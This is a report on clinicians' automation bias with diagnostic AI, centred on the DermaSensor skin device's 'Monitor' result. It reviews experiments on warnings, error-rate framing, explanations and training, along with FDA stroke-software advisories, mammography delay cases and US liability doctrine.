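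However, the gain of 36 assumes that doctors also scan many lesions they believe are benign. The device's label limits its use to lesions that doctors already find suspicious, so the true gain is probably smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

The doctor of the man with the mole on his shoulder blade is already suspicious and is likely to refer him after a positive result, so there is little risk that the doctor will ignore that advice. The device can harm him only if it wrongly shows "Monitor" and the doctor accepts it. Overreliance is therefore the bigger danger for a patient whose doctor is already worried, even if a study is right that underuse is the bigger problem across all patients.

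*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, covered 57 studies. Ten described overreliance or related biases, in which clinicians sometimes accepted incorrect recommendations. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the AI at all. The number of studies that mention a problem doesn't measure how common it is in practice, but reports of both problems make it hard to claim that clinicians as a group trust AI either too much or too little.

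### What makes clinicians more likely to defer

Inexperience is the most consistent factor in whether clinicians follow a wrong result. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study lost the most accuracy, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. This is a concern for a device that FDA authorised specifically for physicians who are not dermatologists.

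Experience doesn't always make doctors better at telling good advice from bad, though. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI in general, which would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of its help. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) found a more encouraging pattern among primary care physicians and medical students diagnosing middle-ear infections. It used one index for being misled by the AI and another for keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. On either index, a value above 1 meant that the problem predominated. Medical students scored 1.4 and 1.1, while clinicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9 and 0.68, so the experienced clinicians were less easily misled and more willing to accept a correction.

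Skill in the particular task may matter more than years in practice. In Micocci's survey, the family doctors who resisted the wrong outputs were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly and were more confident in dermatology. Age, general training and attitude to technology made less difference. But these comparisons involve very few people, because only five of the 50 doctors resisted the AI on diagnosis and seven on management. They also don't show that giving a doctor a dermatoscope would help, because doctors who buy one may already know more about skin.

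Automation bias also increases when the AI's answer is harder to verify, according to the review of medical education. A radiologist who doubts a mark on an image can look at that spot again. A family doctor can't inspect the light pattern that produced "Monitor", and the result comes without a score or a reason. The doctor can only examine the mole again, which may not help much if it was hard to judge the first time. Doctors are therefore least able to notice a wrong result when they most need a second opinion.

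Trust has a less straightforward effect. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who were generally inclined to trust technology trusted and relied on the AI more, though the effect was small. In the nurse pilot, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it is plausible, hard to verify or saves them effort. If so, a manufacturer can't rule out overreliance by asking users how much they trust the device.

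Saving effort probably matters most when a doctor is short of time. The older laboratory research reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to doing several tasks at once, but a doctor answering an online survey about skin lesions has no other patients waiting. Time pressure may therefore make doctors defer more in a clinic than in these surveys, but the surveys can't show how much more.

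Experience with the device may not correct the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians saw how an AI classified each patient, whether the patient received a treatment, and what happened afterwards, yet they still struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. They were not told whether the AI had been validated, and many probably assumed it had. Users of a skin device have even less to learn from, because they seldom find out what happened to the lesions they left alone. When doctors do discover an error, they may overreact. The 2026 scoping review describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. A family doctor who learns that the device missed one patient's melanoma might then disregard its correct warnings about others.

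## Do warnings and training change how clinicians respond in experiments?

A manufacturer or clinic that wants doctors to resist a wrong "Monitor" result can warn them that the device makes mistakes, tell them how often it does, train them, or let them see it fail. Researchers have tested versions of all these, as well as explanations of the AI's result. Most experiments that varied a warning's wording used people without medical training, and the main test of a general warning in doctors was too small to show whether it had no effect or a modest benefit. The most encouraging result in doctors comes from a trial that rated the AI's answer to each case, which a printed label cannot do.

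### Why researchers expected little from instructions

The low expectations come from older research on automation, including Parasuraman and Manzey's review and Skitka's flight task. But Skitka's experimenters warned every student who had the aid that it could fail. The experiment shows that people can still over-rely on a machine after a warning, but it does not show how many more events the students would have missed without one.

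Airlines train pilots to handle faults rather than relying on telling them to be careful. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) describes simulator training in which instructors routinely introduce faults, so that pilots practise diagnosing a problem as well as flying the aircraft by hand. DermaSensor advertises 15 minutes of training, which leaves little time for similar practice.

### General warnings

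The closest test of a general warning in clinicians is a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. They recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist read 15 mammograms, rated each breast separately on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and could click a button to see a supposed AI's suggestions. The researchers had made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong, four too high and four too low.

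Before starting, some radiologists watched a video in which experts on medical AI described its pitfalls. Others watched a video about its benefits, a video about both, or no video. The videos made no significant difference. Overall, radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Just over half of the ratings that were too low came after the radiologist had looked at a suggestion that was also too low, and this happened about equally often in every group.

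The study was too small to show that the warning was useless. It divided the radiologists into seven groups of about 13, three of which were for a separate test of explanations. Each group made about 105 ratings of breasts for which the suggestion was wrong. Even if all those ratings were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 12 percentage points. The video on pitfalls could therefore have raised accuracy from 28% to nearly 40% without producing a significant result.

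The choice of measure may also have hidden an effect of the videos. The researchers compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI by their average error, which was about 0.05 categories, although 36% of all ratings were wrong by at least one category. The average can be that low only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. Half of the planted errors were too high and half were too low, so a video that made radiologists less deferential would hardly change this average. It is unclear whether the researchers also used it to compare the videos.

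Psychologists have compared the wording of warnings more directly, but in people without medical training. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, taught 40 volunteers to spot masses that the researchers had added to normal mammograms. Software drew a red box around suspicious areas, but the box was sometimes in the wrong place or missing. Half the volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly.

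The two groups did not differ significantly in how many masses they missed, but with only 20 people in each, a simple comparison would often fail to detect even a fairly large effect.

Kunar and Watson then recruited 40 more people and used a much blunter message. One group was told that the boxes were often incorrect and then read, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). The other group was told to use the boxes. When the box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04). When the box was in the right place, the groups missed about the same number, so the warning did not seem to reduce how much the software helped.

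However, the blunt warning made no significant difference for cancers on images with no box (p = 0.45). These images are the experiment's closest equivalent to a wrong "Monitor", because the software gave no sign of the cancer. A wrongly placed box instead draws attention to one area while the cancer is in another. The comparison group had also been told to trust the boxes, which may have made them miss more cancers than they would have with no instruction, so some of the warning's apparent benefit could come from that.

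In a third experiment, Kunar and Watson lowered the share of images with a cancer from 50% to 10%. The blunt warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. About 14% of the lesions in DERM-SUCCESS were cancers, so a family doctor's situation is closer to this experiment than to the earlier ones.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success with a general message. Their participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of sample. In an experiment with 198 people, a message about possible errors and biases made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In another, with 243 people, the message again gave some protection, but participants who had the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked alone. Whether the AI's errors were false positives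 or false negatives made no significant difference.

The task may explain why this warning worked. Participants only had to judge whether a sample contained more dark cells or more light ones, and the researchers had first checked that participants could tell. Anyone who looked properly could usually see when the AI was wrong. A warning might likewise prompt a family doctor to look at a mole again, but it can't make a difficult mole easier to judge.

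Another approach is to describe in advance the kinds of mistake an AI tends to make. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* reports experiments with simulated AI diagnosis in which a detailed explanation of this sort mainly affected how participants later rated their knowledge. A doctor could feel better informed after such an explanation and still accept a wrong result.

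### Stating the error rate

Vicente and Matute also tested accuracy figures like those a device label might contain. They asked 175 university students to classify 60 tissue samples with the AI's help and then 25 without it. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The AI misclassified ten of the first 60 samples, all ten of which had the same mixture of cells.

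| What students read | Students | Errors on the ten samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same type of sample without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |

Students who read "20% wrong" followed the fewest of the AI's errors, and they did about as well as the other groups when the AI was right. But they differed significantly from students given no figure only in the second half of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they never differed significantly from students who read "80% correct". The experiment therefore gives some support for telling users about the AI's errors, but only weak evidence that an error rate works better than the matching accuracy rate.

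DermaSensor reports that 97% of lesions marked "Monitor" were benign, which is the more favourable wording. It could instead tell doctors that about 3 in every 100 such lesions were cancers. The change would be easy to make, so even weak evidence of a benefit may be enough to justify it.

An accurate idea of the AI's error rate did not by itself stop students from following its errors. The group given no figure followed the AI's errors most often, but it also gave the most accurate average estimate when Vicente and Matute asked the students afterwards how often the AI had been wrong (22%, against a true rate of 17%).

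The best evidence in physicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint of a randomised trial. Its 72 participants, all trained in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

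Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the accuracy information and traffic lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large.

The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, since the same physicians saw both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped. A physician who knows only that a model is right most of the time has no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, whereas a low rating on a particular case shows that it needs a closer look. DermaSensor's label can give the device's average accuracy, but it can't alert the doctor that the reading for the 58-year-old man's mole is wrong. The trial is therefore weak evidence that better labels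 would protect patients.

### Explaining the AI's result

Some developers show users why the AI reached its result, hoping they will notice when the reasons are bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

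The researchers deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, an unbiased model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI, and a biased model lowered it by 11.3. The explanations did not undo the harm, even though they showed the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

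This is the most convincing negative result in this group of studies because it included more than 450 clinicians, though a small benefit remains possible. The explanations were drawn on an image, and clinicians may not have known how to interpret them. They might have been less likely to overlook a sentence stating that the model had relied on bone density.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also varied the explanations in their mammography study. One group of radiologists saw only the AI's suggestion, another could also open a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking suspicious areas), and a third could open both the heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. The groups made similar errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap for 83% of the mammograms where it was available, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, although it was one click away. The study therefore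 can't show whether the chart would help someone who read it.

Other work on explanations in medical imaging gives little reason to expect more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the increase from adding the explanation was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the scoping review from June 2026, also describes two studies in which clinicians' reliance on AI did not change despite explanations or better integration into their work.

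Showing clinicians the AI's written reasoning may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a preregistered experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three formats of advice from a language model, with 23 to 30 radiologists in each group. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

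A radiologist can check each step of a written explanation against the scan and notice where it goes wrong. People without medical training may benefit in a similar way. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, participants who had misread a radiology report sometimes reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for an AI's wrong prediction. But a "Monitor" result comes with no explanation to check, and a description of the light pattern would mean little to someone who can see only the mole.

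### Keeping the result on file and marking the image

A clinician may also follow a wrong result because disagreeing with it feels risky. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists respond differently when the AI's result stays in the patient's file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The analysis excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study.

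The radiologists worked without AI in the first session and with a supposed AI in the other three. The experimenter told them each time how accurate the AI was, so they knew it was imperfect. In one session they believed the hospital would keep the AI's results, and in another they believed it would delete them. In the last session they again believed the results would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on any X-ray that the AI called abnormal. The AI wrongly called the same four cancers normal in all three sessions.

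| Session | Follow-up scans missed for those four cancers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 0.4% to 16.0% |
| Results kept on file | 33.0% | 21.5% to 46.9% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 17.7% to 38.1% |
| Results kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 9.4% to 39.6% |

Wrong results clearly made the radiologists miss more cancers, but the evidence that anything reduced this harm is much weaker. The difference between keeping and deleting the results could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The difference between the sessions with and without boxes was significant (p = 0.04). However, with five radiologists and four cancers, each percentage is based on only 20 decisions, and the apparent benefit of the boxes amounts to two or three of those decisions.

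The session with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. None of the four cancers had a box, since the AI had called those X-rays normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the images without boxes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

This experiment did not test training in any of its four sessions, although *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites it as evidence that appropriate training makes radiologists less susceptible to incorrect AI results.

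### Training

The most relevant trial on training involved physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the trial's plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

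Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, but the flawed recommendations had errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

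Wrong advice still misled physicians in the trial after a 20-hour course, but all of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 28 points on those cases, or more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial, with 60 physicians, that has the same limitation because all of them had training. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to assign only some physicians to take it, then give the trained and untrained groups the same wrong advice.

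The 2026 trial of traffic lights can be compared indirectly with the first trial, because it also gave trained physicians wrong recommendations in three of six cases. If these lowered its control group's scores by about 14 points, as in the first trial, then the accuracy information and traffic lights recovered about half of the loss. This estimate is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, but it suggests that trained physicians could still improve considerably when shown which answers were doubtful.

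Medical schools are starting to teach these skills earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then practised diagnosis with a chatbot. Family doctors who buy a skin device in mid-career usually won't have taken such a course.

### Seeing the AI fail

Letting people see an AI fail in training, where the failure can't hurt anyone, may reduce overreliance on it. Vicente and Matute cite earlier studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards. They also cite research suggesting that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use an algorithm. In their own experiment, they kept wrong recommendations out of the first ten samples so that an early failure would not put participants off.

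Later failures did not have the same effect. Students who had received no figure for the AI's accuracy followed it more often in the second half of its errors than in the first. Nobody told them when the AI was wrong. A doctor who accepts "Monitor" is usually in the same position and never learns what became of the mole.

The mammography study found no significant difference between radiologists with more and less experience of AI, but it is poor evidence on this point. It used an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, and 71% of the radiologists had never used such software. Radiologists can also use an AI without seeing it fail.

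To test exposure properly, an instructor would have to show doctors cases that the AI got wrong, let them respond, and then reveal the diagnosis. None of these experiments in clinicians did this. For a skin device, suitable cases already exist in DERM-SUCCESS, which has ten cancers marked "Monitor", each with a pathologist's diagnosis. These could give doctors a realistic idea of what a miss looks like, but a course consisting mainly of misses could also teach them to distrust the device far more than its record justifies.

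### From experimental messages to device labels

None of these experiments used the text of a real device's label. DermaSensor's instruction to consider the result with the "totality" of clinically relevant information is weaker than the milder message in Kunar and Watson's study, which warned readers that they could miss a cancer. That message had no detectable effect. The study was small and its participants had no medical training, but its results don't support relying on an even vaguer instruction.

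MelaFind's label was more specific and came close to an instruction to ignore a negative reading. Kunar and Watson tested two messages, and only the blunt one, which was also worded as an instruction, changed how many cancers participants missed. A direct instruction may therefore work better than a caution, but the evidence is limited, and the benefit did not extend to cancers that the software had left unmarked.

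The clinicians in these experiments also made different decisions from the one a family doctor faces. The radiologists in the mammography study chose a category of suspicion, which is a rough guide to whether they would have ordered a biopsy. The physicians in the language-model trials wrote diagnoses and proposed next steps. The radiologists in Bernstein's study decided whether to order another scan, which is the decision most like a referral, but that study varied record-keeping and display and did not test a warning. None of these experiments measured whether a warning changes how many patients get a biopsy or a referral.

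Timing is another reason to be cautious about the favourable results. Vicente and Matute's students read their message immediately before the task and finished soon afterwards. A family doctor may read the instructions for use when the device arrives and scan a worrying mole a year later, after hundreds of uneventful results.

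## Are the instructions followed in practice, and who is liable when they are not?

Clinicians who use diagnostic AI in stroke care may not know what its instructions say. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022), FDA reminded health care providers that software for detecting blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage. FDA wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not be aware of the software's intended use.

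### Stroke software in hospitals

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Treatment is urgent, so some hospitals use software that analyses brain scans as they arrive and flags those with a suspected blockage for a radiologist to read first. Unflagged scans stay in the queue, and a radiologist still reads every one. If everybody follows this procedure, a scan with a false-negative result isn't moved to the front of the queue, but the radiologist can still find the blockage.

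The procedure fails if a doctor takes the absence of an alert to mean that the arteries are open. FDA warned that this could lead to missed diagnoses, injury and death, and advised providers to find out which arteries their software was designed to assess. The size of the problem is unknown because FDA did not describe the real-world information behind its letter or estimate how many providers had misunderstood the software.

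In July 2023 FDA added a reference to a new study by Kunst and colleagues and left its recommendations unchanged. The FDA-funded study tested two cleared products on data from two US medical centres, according to the American College of Radiology (2023), whose members helped conduct it. In the largest arteries, both products were about as sensitive as their manufacturers had reported. They did worse in smaller branches and could not interpret quite a few scans.

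AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reported that the study suggested providers may not know the software's intended use, but FDA had made that point 15 months earlier, and the study's main results concern the software's accuracy. The American College of Radiology says the software often sends results straight to doctors' phones with "minimal to no warning" that they are for triage only, so a doctor may misuse them by acting before a radiologist has checked them. Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, added that small branching arteries are hard to trace on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. Stroke teams also have to do this quickly because the patient is losing brain cells.

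A Dutch evaluation, *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023), followed one product in daily use for a year and 491 scans. The software correctly detected and located 56 of 81 blockages, including 31 of 34 in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery but only 19 of 38 in the next segment. If it gave no alert for any of the other 25, about 6% of the scans without an alert showed a blockage, nearly twice the error rate of DermaSensor's "Monitor" results in DERM-SUCCESS. Staff logged in to the software less often as the year went on, so there was no obvious sign that they were growing more dependent on it.

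Nobody appears to have measured whether practice changed after FDA's letter. *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Aziz, Sriwastwa and colleagues) notes a "surprising lack of information" about even who is using these products. FDA's 2023 update added a new publication, so it is not evidence that the first letter failed.

Stroke patients also have a protection that patients with moles lack, because a radiologist will read the scan whatever the software's result, though perhaps too late. If a family doctor accepts a wrong "Monitor" result, no specialist is due to examine the mole.

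### A negative mammogram and a suspicious lump

Breast imaging has had the same kind of instruction for much longer. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, advises that a negative mammogram should never delay the biopsy of a clinically suspicious lesion, because about 15% of women with a breast cancer that can be felt have a normal mammogram.

Radiologists regard the rule as settled. In a statement published by AuntMinnie, the breast imaging commission of the radiologists' college wrote that "no competent breast imager" would advise against biopsy of a suspicious finding because an additional test was negative. However, a family doctor or other primary care clinician often receives the report and decides what to do next.

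Delays still happen. Among 606 patients with breast cancer whose histories researchers could reconstruct, physicians caused a delay of more than three months for 51. Of these 51, 36% had a normal mammogram, compared with 7% of the other patients. Assuming mammogram results were available for all 606, about 57 patients had a normal one, and roughly 18 of them (a third) had such a delay, compared with about 6% of the remaining patients.

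These figures suggest that physicians often do look further after a normal mammogram, since two-thirds of those patients avoided a long delay. They don't prove that the normal result caused the other delays, because cancers that are hard to see on a mammogram may also be hard to feel. The figures also include no comparison with a time or place without the rule, so they can't show how many delays it prevented.

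*Reducing Physician Delays in Diagnosing Breast Cancer* (Sadovsky, 2002) summarises a study by Goodson and Moore of 454 breast cancers in patients who were having regular mammograms. Diagnosis was delayed for 42 of the cancers. Physicians had told 21 women that their mass was benign without doing a biopsy, and in 14 women the mammogram had not shown the cancer. Women who had come to the doctor about a lump were three times as likely to have a delay as women whose cancer was found by a mammogram or routine examination.

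Biopsy caused some of the delays in this study. Five women had poorly taken needle samples that contained no cancer cells, and pathologists made errors on tissue from four other patients. A doctor who follows all the instructions can therefore still get a false negative from the biopsy that was meant to correct the first test.

Goodson and Moore recommended sampling every mass that a doctor can feel, even if the mammogram shows no sign of cancer. They also advised doctors to concentrate on whether a mass is present and not to interpret what it might be. Their advice is stricter than the insurer's rule, which applies only to "suspicious" lesions and leaves the doctor to decide which ones are suspicious.

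*Delayed Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Weingart, James and Schiff, 2020) describes a case in which a physician assistant at a family practice felt a lump in a 60-year-old woman's breast. It seemed likely to be benign, but the assistant ordered a mammogram and an ultrasound. The radiologist classified the findings as "probably benign", recommended more imaging in six months, and noted that a biopsy should not be delayed if a suspicious mass was felt on physical examination. Reassured by the report, the assistant neither ordered a biopsy nor referred the patient to a surgeon.

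Five months later the lump had grown. Confusion over who should book the surgeon's appointment then caused another eight weeks of delay. By the time of the biopsy, the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes and the spine. Nobody knows whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome of such an aggressive cancer.

The assistant had not clearly disobeyed the report, because its advice applied to a suspicious mass and the assistant had thought from the start that this one was probably benign. Weingart and colleagues suggest that any new lump in a woman of 60 could count as suspicious, and that the assistant may have given the radiologist's reading too much weight. But an instruction that depends on the clinician's suspicion gives little protection when that suspicion is mild and a reassuring result follows. DermaSensor's label has the same weakness where it makes "clinical concern"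 the basis for referring pigmented lesions on darker skin.

The mammography warning was in one respect more likely to work than a device label, because it was in the patient's own report, which the assistant received just before deciding what to do. But the assistant was deferring to a medical specialist who had examined the images, and clinicians may be less willing to defer to a probe.

### Do clinicians read warnings, and do they act on them?

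There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians read a device's instructions. DermaSensor's human factors study showed that practitioners could understand the label in a test, but not that they would read it unprompted in a busy practice. With stroke software, a hospital may receive the instructions when it installs the product, but the doctor who sees the alert on a phone may never have been given them.

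There is more research on official drug warnings, because prescription records show what doctors did before and after them. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed this research and found that some warnings had a quick and strong effect, but many had a delayed effect or none. Recommendations to monitor patients more closely did not generally lead to a lasting increase in monitoring.

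The result on monitoring is probably more relevant to diagnostic AI. A doctor can comply with a warning against a drug by prescribing something else, and a pharmacy system can remind them to. A request to monitor patients adds work to every later consultation. The instruction to weigh a "Monitor" result against the rest of the examination is closer to a monitoring request, and it is even harder to enforce because no record shows whether the doctor did it.

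According to the drug research, a warning can change practice if it names a specific action and reaches doctors through several channels, including professional bodies and the news. FDA's stroke letter met some of these conditions, since FDA sent it separately from the label and the trade press covered it. But there is no record, like a prescription, of whether a doctor looks at a scan more carefully after reading such a letter.

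### Why few missed cancers reach FDA's database

In its stroke letter, FDA encouraged providers to report problems through MedWatch, its reporting programme. Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians. Manufacturers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, though their requirements differ somewhat. The federal definition of a user facility excludes physicians' offices, so a family doctor who scans moles with DermaSensor in an ordinary office has no legal duty to report a missed melanoma.

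The manufacturer's duty is of limited help because it covers only events the manufacturer learns about. A dermatologist who diagnoses a missed cancer months later may not know that another doctor used the device. Even comparing both doctors' records may not show whether the mole was already cancerous when it was scanned.

A doctor who does connect the cancer with the scan has reasons not to report the missed result. The report would describe their own decision not to refer the patient, and they may worry about a lawsuit. They may also see nothing unusual to report. The company states that the device misses some cancers, so one wrong "Monitor" result looks like normal performance.

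The reports that do arrive could still reveal a pattern, such as several doctors describing missed melanomas of the same unusual type. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the database doesn't record how many lesions doctors scanned or how many missed cancers went unreported.

Lawsuits reveal some cases that voluntary reports miss, since an injured patient has a strong reason to find out what happened. But lawsuits are also a biased sample, because patients with worse outcomes are more likely to sue and a lawyer may decline a case that is hard to prove.

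### What lawsuits over mammograms suggest

False-negative mammograms have produced lawsuits for decades. In 1990 the Roanoke Times reported on a study of claims over delayed breast cancer diagnosis. The most common reason for delay, in 55% of cases, was that the examination findings had not impressed the physician. Negative mammogram reports were a reason in 35%. In a later analysis described by CancerNetwork, a researcher named Kern found that the typical claim involved a young woman who had found a mass herself and then had a false-negative mammogram.

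More recent claims involved a wider range of failures. Weingart and colleagues cite an insurers' study of 562 breast cancer claims from 2009 to 2014, in which misinterpreted tests contributed to 49% of the delays. Ordering a test late or not at all contributed to 27%, and getting a consultation late or not at all contributed to 17%. A claim could have more than one cause.

*Mammography and the Patient Information Form* (Berlin and Homer, 2009) describes a case in which the clinician who received a negative result bore the whole cost. A 42-year-old woman told her family physician that she thought she felt a lump. He was unsure whether there was one and sent her for a mammogram, which the radiologist read as negative. The physician said he had telephoned her, asked her to come back in three months and told her to return at once if anything changed. She said nobody had told her to return for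 another examination.

She came back a year later with a definite mass, which proved to be cancer and had spread to three lymph nodes. She sued both doctors. The physician's notes contained only the words "Patient informed of mammogram results", so his lawyer doubted that a jury would believe his account. The parties settled for $500,000, all of it attributed to the family physician.

The radiologist was dropped from the lawsuit, largely because the paperwork didn't mention a lump or give any apparent reason to take extra views. The family physician's office had ordered a "screening" examination, which is for women without symptoms, and the patient had written "routine" as her reason for coming. The case shows how responsibility can end up with the doctor who knew about the symptom, although one settlement can't establish a legal rule.

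A doctor who accepts a "Monitor" result would be in a similar position. Suppose the 58-year-old man's mole turns out to be melanoma. His lawyer could point out that the device's label forbids using the result as the sole criterion for a diagnosis, and ask what else the doctor considered. The doctor can answer with notes that describe the uneven border, give the reasons for waiting and set a date for another examination. A doctor who wrote down only the result may have trouble showing that they used any judgement of their own.

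### US law on warnings to physicians

In most US states, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or devices meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the physician, and usually does not have to warn the patient directly. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine because the physician stands between the manufacturer and the patient and can apply the warning to the individual case.

A patient who sues the manufacturer over a poor warning generally has to show that a better one would have changed what the physician did. This can be difficult if the physician never read the warning, and the manufacturer may then escape liability. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a widow who claimed that the maker of an antidepressant should have warned of a risk of suicide. The prescribing doctor had not read the manufacturer's material, so a stronger warning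 would have made no difference.

Courts judge the physician by a separate standard, the care that a reasonably competent physician would have given in the same circumstances. Many courts let juries consider a manufacturer's instructions as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of that standard. DermaSensor's label is vague, so a patient could argue that the physician failed to consider the "totality" of the information, and the physician could reply that the label doesn't specify how much weight to give any part of it.

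The device's route to market also affects who can be sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims against the maker of a device that has full premarket approval. MelaFind and Nevisense both had this approval, so a patient harmed by a false negative would have had a much harder case against the manufacturer than against the dermatologist. State malpractice law still applies to the doctor.

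FDA's order of March 2026 may reduce this difference by making it easier to sue the manufacturers of newer skin devices, which no longer need that approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that had reached the market through substantial equivalence instead. Manufacturers may keep some protection. They could argue that FDA's special controls on labelling are federal requirements that a state court cannot add to, and courts have accepted similar arguments for some other products.

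### The "moral crumple zone"

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

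For diagnostic AI, the argument is that a warning shifts blame more than it prevents harm. The manufacturer writes that the doctor must use clinical judgement. If the doctor then follows a wrong result, as many do in experiments, the manufacturer can point to the instruction. In breast imaging, AuntMinnie reported a recommendation that radiology practices reduce lawsuits by having patients sign a sheet stating that a negative mammogram does not rule out cancer. The sheet may also prompt a woman to come back if a lump grows, but she can't order a biopsy herself.

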